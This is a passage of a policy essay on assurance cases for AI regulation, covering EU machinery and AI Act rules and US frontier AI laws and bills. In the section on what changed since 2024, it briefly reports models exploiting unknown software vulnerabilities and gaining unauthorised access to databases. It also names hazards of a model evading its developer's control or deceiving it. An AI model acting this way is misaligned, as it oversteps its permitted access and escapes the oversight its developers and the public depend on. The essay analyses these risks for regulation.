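1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005, or about one in 200

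If the limit for the whole robot were one in 500, the provider would have to reduce some of the risks it had already accepted. A standard can set out this calculation, but not how to add a risk of injury to a risk of discrimination, because that requires a decision about how much each harm matters.

Standards committees can supply most of the right-hand column. But the EU legislature has not set an acceptance criterion, so a committee must choose one itself or accept more cases like Anna's and Bert's.

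Researchers have tried to make the Act's requirements measurable. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Kelly, Zafar and colleagues (2024) extend an existing product quality model to AI and map the Act's requirements to quality attributes, which they want to refine into measurable characteristics. They then use contracts to derive technical requirements for the companies involved, which could help a supplier and a manufacturer divide the work on one safety argument. Fraunhofer IKS's *Whitepaper EU AI Act* combines an extended quality model with an example argument in Goal Structuring Notation, so a provider can see how a claim connects to evidence.

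*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) is more detailed, dividing the obligations into eleven groups and listing checks for each. It distinguishes controls, which examine processes and safeguards, from tests, which examine behaviour. The seven checks for human oversight are all controls. One, for example, is to confirm that an operator can take over at any time. An assessor could therefore complete all seven without finding out whether a tired operator would notice the danger.

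Five of the seven robustness checks are tests. One is to assess whether the provider has exposed the system to extreme loads or edge cases, and Bert could answer yes after a very hot day in August. Buscemi and colleagues intend their list as a reusable reference and don't claim that it is exhaustive. It gives an assessor good questions but no criteria for deciding which answers are good enough.

### What the Machinery Regulation adds

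The Machinery Regulation contains a broader safety claim. Manufacturers must design a machine so that people can operate, adjust and maintain it without being put at risk, under the foreseen conditions and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This claim covers the whole machine, including its brakes, so it suits the yard robot better than a claim about the AI alone. But no moving machine is free of risk, so in practice the manufacturer again has to decide how much risk may remain.

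The regulation also has requirements for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". One forbids the machine from acting beyond its defined task and movement space. That is a claim about the system which a manufacturer can test, but a yard robot could stay inside its yard and still run someone over. Another requires recording data about safety-related decisions, an artefact that helps authorities investigate. Neither requirement could replace a claim about detecting people in time.

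Manufacturers of safety components that use machine learning, and of machines that contain such components, have three routes to conformity, each involving a notified body.

| Route | What the notified body examines | When it would suit the yard robot |
|---|---|---|
| Type examination, followed by the manufacturer's own production control (modules B and C) | A sample robot and its documentation | The manufacturer sells many identical robots |
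| Full quality assurance (module H) | Mainly the manufacturer's quality management system | The manufacturer regularly develops new models |
| Unit verification (module G) | The individual robot | The manufacturer builds one for a particular customer |

An assurance case would be useful on every route, though for different reasons. With a type examination, it has to explain why results from the sample apply to the other robots. Under full quality assurance, the notified body needs a way to check that good procedures lead to safe products, because Bert could follow a well-documented test procedure that doesn't include testing in rain.

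It is not completely clear which products need these routes because, as Locherer and colleagues note, "self-evolving" could cover any software that learned from data during training, or only software that keeps learning after the sale. On the narrow reading, a manufacturer could freeze its model before selling the robot and avoid a compulsory third-party assessment on this ground. The robot might then also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, which for products depends on whether they need such an assessment. Legislators should settle the definition before committees write detailed tests, because the people in the yard face the same danger on either reading.

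### Do notified bodies lack an argument?

According to Locherer and colleagues, notified bodies have no accepted, systematic way of assessing AI in safety components, and there may be too few bodies able to do this work. Traditional tests can mislead them. One such test requires a sensor to detect a black cylinder. A conventional sensor that passes will probably detect other objects of similar size and brightness, but a learned model could memorise the cylinder and still miss a crouching driver.

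Locherer and colleagues call an "efficient" assurance argument the missing link. An assessor should be able to examine its claims, reasoning and evidence separately and decide whether the risk is tolerable without retesting the complete system. This requires precise claims, a rigorous chain from claims to evidence, and models and assumptions that can be validated. The developer also has to build the argument while developing the system, using tools and methods that others have already examined.

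A manufacturer could reuse parts of the argument under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Both laws require technical documentation that covers the system's capabilities and limitations. The AI Act also requires a risk management system, which supplies hazards and control measures, and monitoring after sale, which can provide data for safety performance indicators. For example, a person-detection system could raise an alarm after five missed detections in successive frames.

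This indicator can show that it was wrong to assume a camera's misses are independent. If a camera missed 1% of frames independently, it would miss five particular frames in a row only once in ten billion times (0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). One such sequence would therefore suggest that the misses share a cause, such as fog or a dirty lens. The robot still needs a second source of information to record that the camera missed somebody.

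Notified bodies would benefit from clearer arguments, but the phrase "missing link" is too strong. The paper analyses the legal requirements and doesn't report a trial in which assessors used such an argument. A precise claim also needs a limit, and although an argument can state that limit, its structure can't justify it. A notified body reading a well-written case would see immediately that Bert permits one miss in 100, but it would still have no legal threshold that entitled it to reject him.

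They also suggest that the certification authority create representative test data the developer has never seen, which would directly address the cylinder problem. The data would give assessors independent evidence, whereas an assurance case consists largely of evidence the manufacturer chose. The authority would have to replace the data regularly, because a manufacturer would learn something about the test each time it failed and came back with an improved model.

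Locherer and colleagues, like Beining, expect small companies to struggle with the cost, which large companies can spread over many products. They note that monitoring requires equipment and cooperation at the customer's site, which not every factory will want to provide. They declare no competing interests, but two of the four work for ifm electronic, a company in the industry they describe.

### A robot moved from one law to another

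Their account of the legal procedure assumes that the AI Act applies to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026 the EU changed this with Regulation 2026/1744, which moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. These include the rule for classifying products as high-risk and a new article on testing in real conditions, but not Articles 9 to 15 or 17.

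For machinery, the requirements will instead apply through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add rules on high-risk AI to it by adopting delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These rules must reflect Articles 9 to 15 and 17 of the AI Act, as well as its articles on keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must also provide a level of protection consistent with the Act.

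| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where other product laws make parts of the AI Act unnecessary |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to listed uses such as recruitment, 16 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2028 | They apply to products such as lifts, a year later than planned; the new machinery rules must apply by the same date |

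A camera that detects people in a lift door will therefore fall directly under the AI Act, while the same camera on a yard robot will fall under the amended Machinery Regulation. From January 2027 until the delegated acts take effect, which could be more than 18 months, only the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements will apply to the robot.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which now covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety but not AI that only improves convenience or performance. The robot's person detector clearly qualifies. A program that chooses routes to save battery power would qualify only if a fault in it could send the robot somewhere dangerous. The manufacturer therefore has to make a small safety argument to find out whether the full requirements apply.

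The delegated acts are the best opportunity in current EU law to try what Adler and Kläs recommended. If the Commission copies the AI Act's wording into the machinery rules, they will also leave "acceptable" risk undefined. It could instead require every manufacturer to state a limit on dangerous failures, justify it against current practice and demonstrate that the machine meets it, including in difficult conditions. One limit can't suit every machine, but the structure of clause C could apply to most of them. The European Parliament and the Council would each have two months to object, and either could extend that period by two more. They could block a delegated act but not rewrite a weak claim in it.

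Products already on sale may never have to meet the AI Act's requirements. The Act applies to most earlier high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the recitals in the Future of Life Institute's reprint, one unit sold lawfully before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A manufacturer could sell a lift with an AI-controlled door in July 2028 and keep producing it unchanged for years. If it retrained the door's AI model in 2029, someone would have to decide whether that was a significant design change. A standard that defined which changes call for new trials would also help decide this.

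### Late standards and common specifications

The Commission's standardisation request of May 2023 covered subjects that largely match Articles 9 to 17, including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. JTC 21, a joint technical committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the work. In July 2026 the EU legislature gave late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among its main reasons for postponing the high-risk requirements.

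A committee could require an assurance case even though the Act doesn't mention one. It could map the structure of the case to Article 11's duty to demonstrate compliance, which would give Annex Z a legal provision to refer to. Alternatively, it could permit an assurance case as one form of documentation. That would be easier to agree on, but notified bodies would still receive files in many forms.

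The 2026 regulation also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies, without undue delay, for documents that help manufacturers satisfy the AI Act and other product laws together. According to the recitals, these documents should build on harmonised standards already cited in the Official Journal. They will therefore depend on the general AI standards, and a delay in those standards will probably delay them too.

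Until machinery has its own cited standards for AI, a manufacturer can follow those cited under the AI Act and receive a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation. This avoids duplicating standards, but it also means that a yard robot could be presumed to conform on the basis of a general standard that contains no tests for yard robots.

Missing standards also affect who can assess lifts and other products still fully under the AI Act. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. The amended Act allows this for high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. If the standard for remaining risk covers only part of Article 9, the manufacturer must involve a notified body. A standards committee will therefore be under pressure to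 claim full coverage in Annex Z, even where coverage is only partial.

If the standards bodies fail to deliver suitable standards, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. Following them also gives a presumption of conformity. A provider that chooses another solution must justify that the solution is at least equivalent, so common specifications can restrict designs more than a voluntary standard does.

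Common specifications would also change who decides, because representatives of the member states vote on them but have no veto over the harmonised standards for the Act. The Commission would therefore have a better mandate than a private committee to set a limit on missed people, but it would lack the committee's technical knowledge. The most useful common specification might then be a short one that set acceptance criteria and left the test methods to engineers, if the Commission could find a legal basis for dividing the work like this.

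### General methods and sector limits

Bisconti and Galisai propose a two-layer system in which general standards specify methods and evidence, and sector profiles set limits. A general standard might define how to test a model under stress and how to report uncertainty. A hospital profile could then set a minimum sensitivity (the share of patients with a disease whom the system identifies), and a rail profile could use the same family of tests with different limits.

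The case for this division is strongest where AI is a component. A program that predicts machine failures causes little harm by itself. The danger depends on whether engineers trust its warnings and how the company schedules repairs. A general committee can't know these things for every workplace, but it can require each provider to connect its claims to evidence in the same order, which would make products easier to compare.

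General methods also need to work for systems that give different outputs to the same input. Bisconti and Galisai propose that laboratories look for stable measurements instead of identical outputs. Laboratories would first measure a model with fixed settings, then vary the conditions and report how much the results change across runs and types of hardware. This would help one laboratory check another's figures. Stable results can still be irrelevant, however. Bert's summer trials could produce the same miss rate every time without showing what the miss rate would be in rain.

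The two layers are harder to separate than the proposal suggests. Suppose the general standard defined a miss as one video frame in which the camera failed to detect a person, and the machinery profile allowed one miss in 10,000 frames. A camera that missed one frame in 100 at scattered moments would fail, although it might never miss anyone for long enough to delay braking. The general committee's definition would then have excluded a safe robot, even though the committee set no limit. Its definitions therefore need to let each sector choose which event counts as a miss, such as an encounter in which the robot fails to stop.

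Bisconti and Galisai warn that sector authorities and digital authorities may each assume the other is checking something. Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements reduces this danger for the yard robot, because most of the obligations that apply to it will be in one law. The danger remains for lifts and medical devices, where an expert on the product and an expert on AI may have to assess different parts of the same argument.

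Timing is a greater difficulty. A committee can write a general standard before anyone agrees on limits for robots, trains or hospitals, so that standard will probably come first. Providers could then produce well-structured assurance cases around limits they chose themselves. Profiles for familiar products might follow within a few years, but the manufacturer of a new kind of machine might wait much longer. In the meantime, its notified body would have to decide whether the manufacturer's own limit was strict enough.

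## What frontier AI laws ask developers to show

Developers of frontier AI choose their own safety limits, and three American states now require the largest developers to publish those limits and keep to them. California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that they amount to a national standard because developers offer the same models in every state.

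A law of this kind could require a developer to establish one of two top-level claims: that it published a safety framework and followed it, or that the model's remaining risk is acceptable. A company can support the first claim with records and an honest auditor. The second also requires an argument that following the framework keeps the risk low enough. Buhl and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024, before any of the three laws existed. They wrote that a safety case must show that the developer followed the framework and also justify the framework itself, for example by explaining why a model below the company's capability thresholds is safe enough to release.

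### Three state laws, one claim

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such a model whose annual revenue is above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from using its models internally.

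The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. A standards committee could use this definition as a list of hazards.

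But the law sets no limit on how much catastrophic risk may remain. Developers must describe how they review the "adequacy of mitigations" before they deploy a model, but they decide what is adequate. The legislature's findings state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the findings don't require developers to do so.

Suppose Anna and Bert each start a frontier AI company. Anna promises in her framework that outside biologists will finish testing every model four weeks before release, and that she will withhold any model that helps a novice make a pathogen. Bert promises in his to give each model a multiple-choice biology quiz and release it unless it answers every question correctly. Both publish their frameworks and follow them, so both comply. If Anna's biologists then finish one test a week late and find nothing wrong, she has broken her framework and risks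 a civil penalty of up to $1 million, while Bert still complies even if his model could help a terrorist.

The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise little. Publication works against this, because outsiders can compare frameworks, and companies must publish their justification for any material change within 30 days. But public scrutiny may not be enough. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, though it gives no examples.

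SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If Bert announced that the remaining risk was acceptable, California's attorney general could ask what he based this on. The law doesn't require him to make that claim, so a cautious lawyer would advise him to leave it out and publish just his quiz results.

New York's wording is slightly stricter. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects, while California's law uses "approaches" instead of "handles". An inspector could more easily reject a vague framework in New York, but the top-level claim is the same in both states.

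The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment repealed that text and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower" and "very light-touch". Legislators were therefore able to word a duty about the remaining risk but lacked the political agreement to keep it. The duty would also have needed a definition of "unreasonable".

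Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify as the main step beyond the other two states. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, but the framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028. According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own framework and must have no financial interest in the developer. Such an auditor would report Anna's late test and confirm that Bert gave his quiz. The audit makes the first claim more trustworthy but doesn't require anyone to support the second.

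Two other California bills dealt with verifiers. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in injury lawsuits. The bill would have needed a test for certification, which again raises the question of how much risk is acceptable. AB 1405, as proposed the same year, would have made auditors more accountable, whatever claim they were checking, by creating a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

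### How a standard could enter through the framework

The first of SB 53's ten subjects is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". New York's law uses almost the same words. This wording is weaker than any of the usual ways a law gives a standard legal effect, because a developer can comply by explaining that it considered the available standards and adopted none of them.

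However, if a developer's framework commits it to following a particular standard, the duty to comply with the framework makes that standard binding. If Anna promised in her framework to write assurance cases in the form set out in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 and then stopped using that form, the attorney general could seek a penalty. But Anna would have chosen the standard and the edition, and she could drop both by publishing a modified framework with her reasons.

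A standards body could build on this most easily with a standard for the claim that a developer follows its framework, with a sub-claim for each of the ten subjects and rules about what records an auditor should see. Illinois auditors could use it from 2028. But it would only produce compliance cases, and Bert could write a strong one about his quiz. A standard for the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable would need an acceptance criterion. SB 53 contains none, so the standards body would have to choose one or let each developer do so.

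California comes closer to the American aviation rules only on incident reporting. Its Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document counts as complying with California's reporting rules to the extent that it does so. The legislature could create a similar route for demonstrating safety and open it to private standards, but it would first have to require developers to demonstrate safety.

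### The European code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers that could affect the whole Union. Providers must evaluate these models, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The article is even less specific than the rules for high-risk systems, which at least require the remaining risk to be acceptable, so an Annex Z based on it would have few specific requirements to refer to.

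Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, commit to defining criteria for accepting each systemic risk, usually as levels of capability with a safety margin. They must then determine whether the risks are acceptable and proceed only if they are. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this conclusion and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This report has most of the parts of a safety case, including a top-level claim that the risks are acceptable, an argument and a scope.

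Signatories choose their own criteria, so Bert could still choose a weak one. But he would have to explain to the AI Office why a model that fails one quiz question poses an acceptable risk, whereas in California he only has to show that he gave the quiz. Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider that doesn't follow the voluntary code must show another adequate way of complying with Article 55. A committee writing an assurance-case standard for frontier AI could therefore start from the code, but developers would keep choosing the limits unless the Commission set or approved them.

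### What was missing in 2024, and what has changed

Buhl and colleagues suggested that regulators use safety cases to assess whether developers meet safety requirements. Developers would choose the methods that suited their system, and the regulator would assume the system was unsafe until a convincing argument showed otherwise. Buhl and colleagues thought this would draw on developers' expertise and remain workable as the technology changed.

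They also listed three obstacles. Methods for writing safety cases for frontier AI were at an early stage. Nobody knew how to assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Neither developers nor regulators had the processes and staff to review safety cases. They therefore recommended that governments encourage voluntary safety cases, support research and outside reviewers, and consider using safety cases in future regulation.

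Their sketch of a safety case shows how far frontier AI is from the yard robot. For illustration, they define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least 10⁻⁷ per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. To support a claim that the risk is lower, at 95% confidence and from experience alone, a developer would need this many years of operation without such an event:

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁷) ≈ 30 million

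The sketch therefore relies on an "inability argument", which is that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer defines capability red lines with experts, tests the model against them and adds a margin for improvements after release.

Since then, three states have turned frameworks from a voluntary practice into a legal duty. In 2024, only four companies had published one, and 16 had promised to. But the inability argument no longer works for some of the most capable models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards hold, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe.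 Making either argument requires the safety techniques that Buhl and colleagues found missing. Reviewers also remain in short supply. ARI writes that no independent private assurance market exists yet, and wants the government to provide the first assessments.

In September 2026 OpenAI went further than the state laws when it said that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue. A case at that stage has a different top-level claim from a case for release. The developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has to predict the model's abilities, perhaps from smaller models or earlier stages of the same run. It also has to argue that the training itself is safe, including that nobody can steal the model and that the model can't act outside the company's control. A law that adopts this idea should therefore state two claims, one for training and one for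 release. This would partly answer Feakins and colleagues' objection that safety cases for AI begin too late.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It grew out of one part of their earlier draft of a Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

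The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates the two claims more clearly than any of the state laws. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own framework, as in Illinois. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether their framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A company with $4 billion in revenue could therefore train a model as dangerous as a very large developer's and face only the compliance audit, with no required assessment of the second claim.

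Unusually, the bill defines "acceptable". The mitigation must be adequate to ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large both are. A verifier could apply this test, but it might permit a lot of danger. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion in a year and has a 10% chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is:

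0.1 × 1,000 × $10 million = $1 billion

The benefits outweigh the risk by 20 to 1, so the model passes, even if the developer declined to spend $5 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk. The British test from the Edwards case would require that safeguard, because its cost is tiny compared with the $500 million of expected harm it would prevent. A numerical limit could exclude the model altogether. A verifier might give extra weight to catastrophes, but the definition doesn't require this or address people who bear the risk without sharing the benefits.

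Section 5 also doesn't require developers to pass the assessment. The verifier reports at least every six months and recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer must send this opinion to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The section's penalties of up to $1 million per day apply to failures such as not hiring a verifier, withholding information or misreporting, but not to inadequate safeguards alone.

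If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model, including its development and internal use. A developer whose safeguards were inadequate but whose model posed no imminent danger would face publicity and perhaps closer scrutiny, though section 5 would let it keep selling the model. This helps explain why ARI says that no law or proposal requires developers' safety practices to "adequately address the risks".

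The bill would still give standards writers much more to work with than SB 53. Each verifier must submit a plan with its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary may license the verifier only if every element of the plan is adequate. A verifier could propose an assurance-case standard as its method, and the government's decision would resemble the FAA's acceptance of a means of compliance. The verifier must also report within seven days if new information invalidates an earlier finding that the risk was acceptable. It can lose its licence if models it verified fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer didn't make.

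Co-sponsor Scott Peters praises the bill's "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The transparency rules are fairly clear, but the safety standards would depend heavily on regulations the Under Secretary has yet to write and on the plans that verifiers propose.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill in Congress. Politico published a leaked copy in October 2026. The details here come from press reports and a law firm's summary, and the company may change the draft. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review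 each developer and its models.

The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that more than 50 people would die or suffer serious injury, or that damage would exceed $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

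These thresholds are close to California's, which define what a developer's framework must deal with under SB 53, but in Anthropic's draft they also define what the government must prove before it can stop a model. Suppose the tests on Bert's model leave a 5% chance that it could guide someone through making a pathogen. Bert would probably fail if he had to show that the risk was acceptable, and Commerce would probably fail if it had to show that a catastrophe was imminent. With the same evidence, the model would stay off the market under the first rule and on it under the second.

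Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports two main criticisms of the draft bill from Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer. The draft sets no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and it makes a model much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI adds that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft forbids payment that depends on the result, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

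Under both bills, the government must show that a model is dangerous enough to stop. The FRONTIER Act makes this easier, because the Secretary's emergency order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, without a judge's prior approval. Anthropic's procedure would better protect developers from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but would delay action when the danger is real.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the proposal lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. After the criticism, the company told lawmakers that its wording on preemption (which state laws the bill would override) was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Changing that wording alone would not answer either of Hashim's objections.

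### Binding federal standards

ARI wants the government to set mandatory standards, with developers advising but not deciding. Models would have to pass an evaluation before release, and a clearly defined procedure would let the authorities restrict dangerous ones. Government assessors would check compliance until a private market for assessments matured. ARI also opposes presuming that developers who comply with federal rules are free of liability under other laws. Without that presumption, an American standard would be less valuable to developers than a harmonised standard is in Europe, but a customer or victim could still sue if the standard had missed something.

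Of the American proposals, ARI's conditions come closest to requiring the second claim. They require a model with dangerous capabilities to have "adequate safeguards", but they don't define "adequate", the claim's most difficult word. ARI argues that principles alone seldom make useful legislative text, and has promised a detailed proposal. It reports that the Senate Commerce Committee planned to consider frontier AI legislation. A Senate draft would be judged, like the others, on whether it requires the developer to show that the remaining risk is below a stated limit.

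The table sets out the claims that these texts would have someone support.

| Text | Status | Claim | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | The developer published a framework and follows it | The attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Enforcement from January 2027 | The same, with a more detailed framework | State authorities |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework and audit duties from January 2028 | The same | An independent auditor |
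| EU Article 55 and code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Systemic risks are acceptable by the developer's own criteria | The AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in a House committee | The developer follows its framework; for very large developers, benefits also outweigh catastrophic risk | An auditor; for very large developers, also a licensed verifier |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft, known from press reports | The developer tested its models and published its plans | A registered evaluator |
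| ARI's conditions | Advocacy proposal | The developer meets government safety standards | The government at first |

### Whether to wait for more evidence

Ziosi and her co-authors defend California's approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they act too late, society may suffer serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence about it and lets public bodies verify their claims. Lawmakers can then use what the state has learned when they write later laws. One of the authors has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, but their argument should still be judged on its merits. Nevada's first law on driverless cars illustrates the risk of defining a new technology too soon.

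How well the approach works depends on what evidence the law produces. California counts theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. If a model broke into a company's database and hurt nobody, the incident might never appear in the state's reports unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for both kinds of incident, so it would bring in reports of many more near misses. The Carnegie report itself accepts that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

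Near misses matter because catastrophes are too rare to learn from by counting. If they happened at a constant rate of 0.6 a year, the chance of five years without one would be:

e^(−0.6 × 5) ≈ 0.05

Five years without a catastrophe would therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one every 20 months. No society would accept a rate near that, and the models in the fifth year would be quite different from those in the first.

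More evidence also can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Better tests might show that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year, but somebody would still have to decide whether that is too much. Officials already make such decisions without a stated criterion. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. If the law stated a claim, developers would at least know what they had to show to get such a restriction lifted.

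The better reason to wait is that developers may not be able to support the claim. If a law banned every release that lacked a convincing safety case, and nobody knew how to write one for the most capable models, regulators would have to halt those releases or accept weak arguments. Some people would welcome a halt, but a legislature should decide on one openly instead of causing it by accident. Accepting weak arguments would be worse, because the Nimrod safety case showed how an accepted document can reassure people about a danger that nobody has controlled.

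A legislature could state the claim now and delay the power to refuse. For example:

> Clause D:
>
> (1) Before deploying a frontier model, or using it extensively within the company, a large frontier developer must give the regulator an assurance case for the claim that the remaining catastrophic risk is below the limit set by the regulator.
>
> (2) The developer must identify every step of the argument that it cannot yet support.
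>
> (3) From a date that the legislature sets, the developer must not deploy or extensively use the model until the regulator has accepted the assurance case.

Paragraphs (1) and (2) would produce better evidence than a framework does. Under SB 53, Anna might report that her model is below her third threshold, while Bert might report that his passed the quiz, and nobody could compare the two reports. Under clause D, both would have to argue for the same claim, and researchers and standards bodies could use their lists of unsupported steps to see where to work first. Bert would have a reason to leave gaps off his list, so the regulator would need reviewers who could find them and penalties for concealing them.

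In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage suggests keeping the state laws useful in such a system by placing each model's safety case inside a larger case for the whole organisation. The larger case would refer to outside assessment and whistleblower protection. The statement "We follow our framework" would then support the claim about risk without replacing it. Anna's late test would be a small weakness in her case, and the regulator could ask Bert why a quiz is enough.
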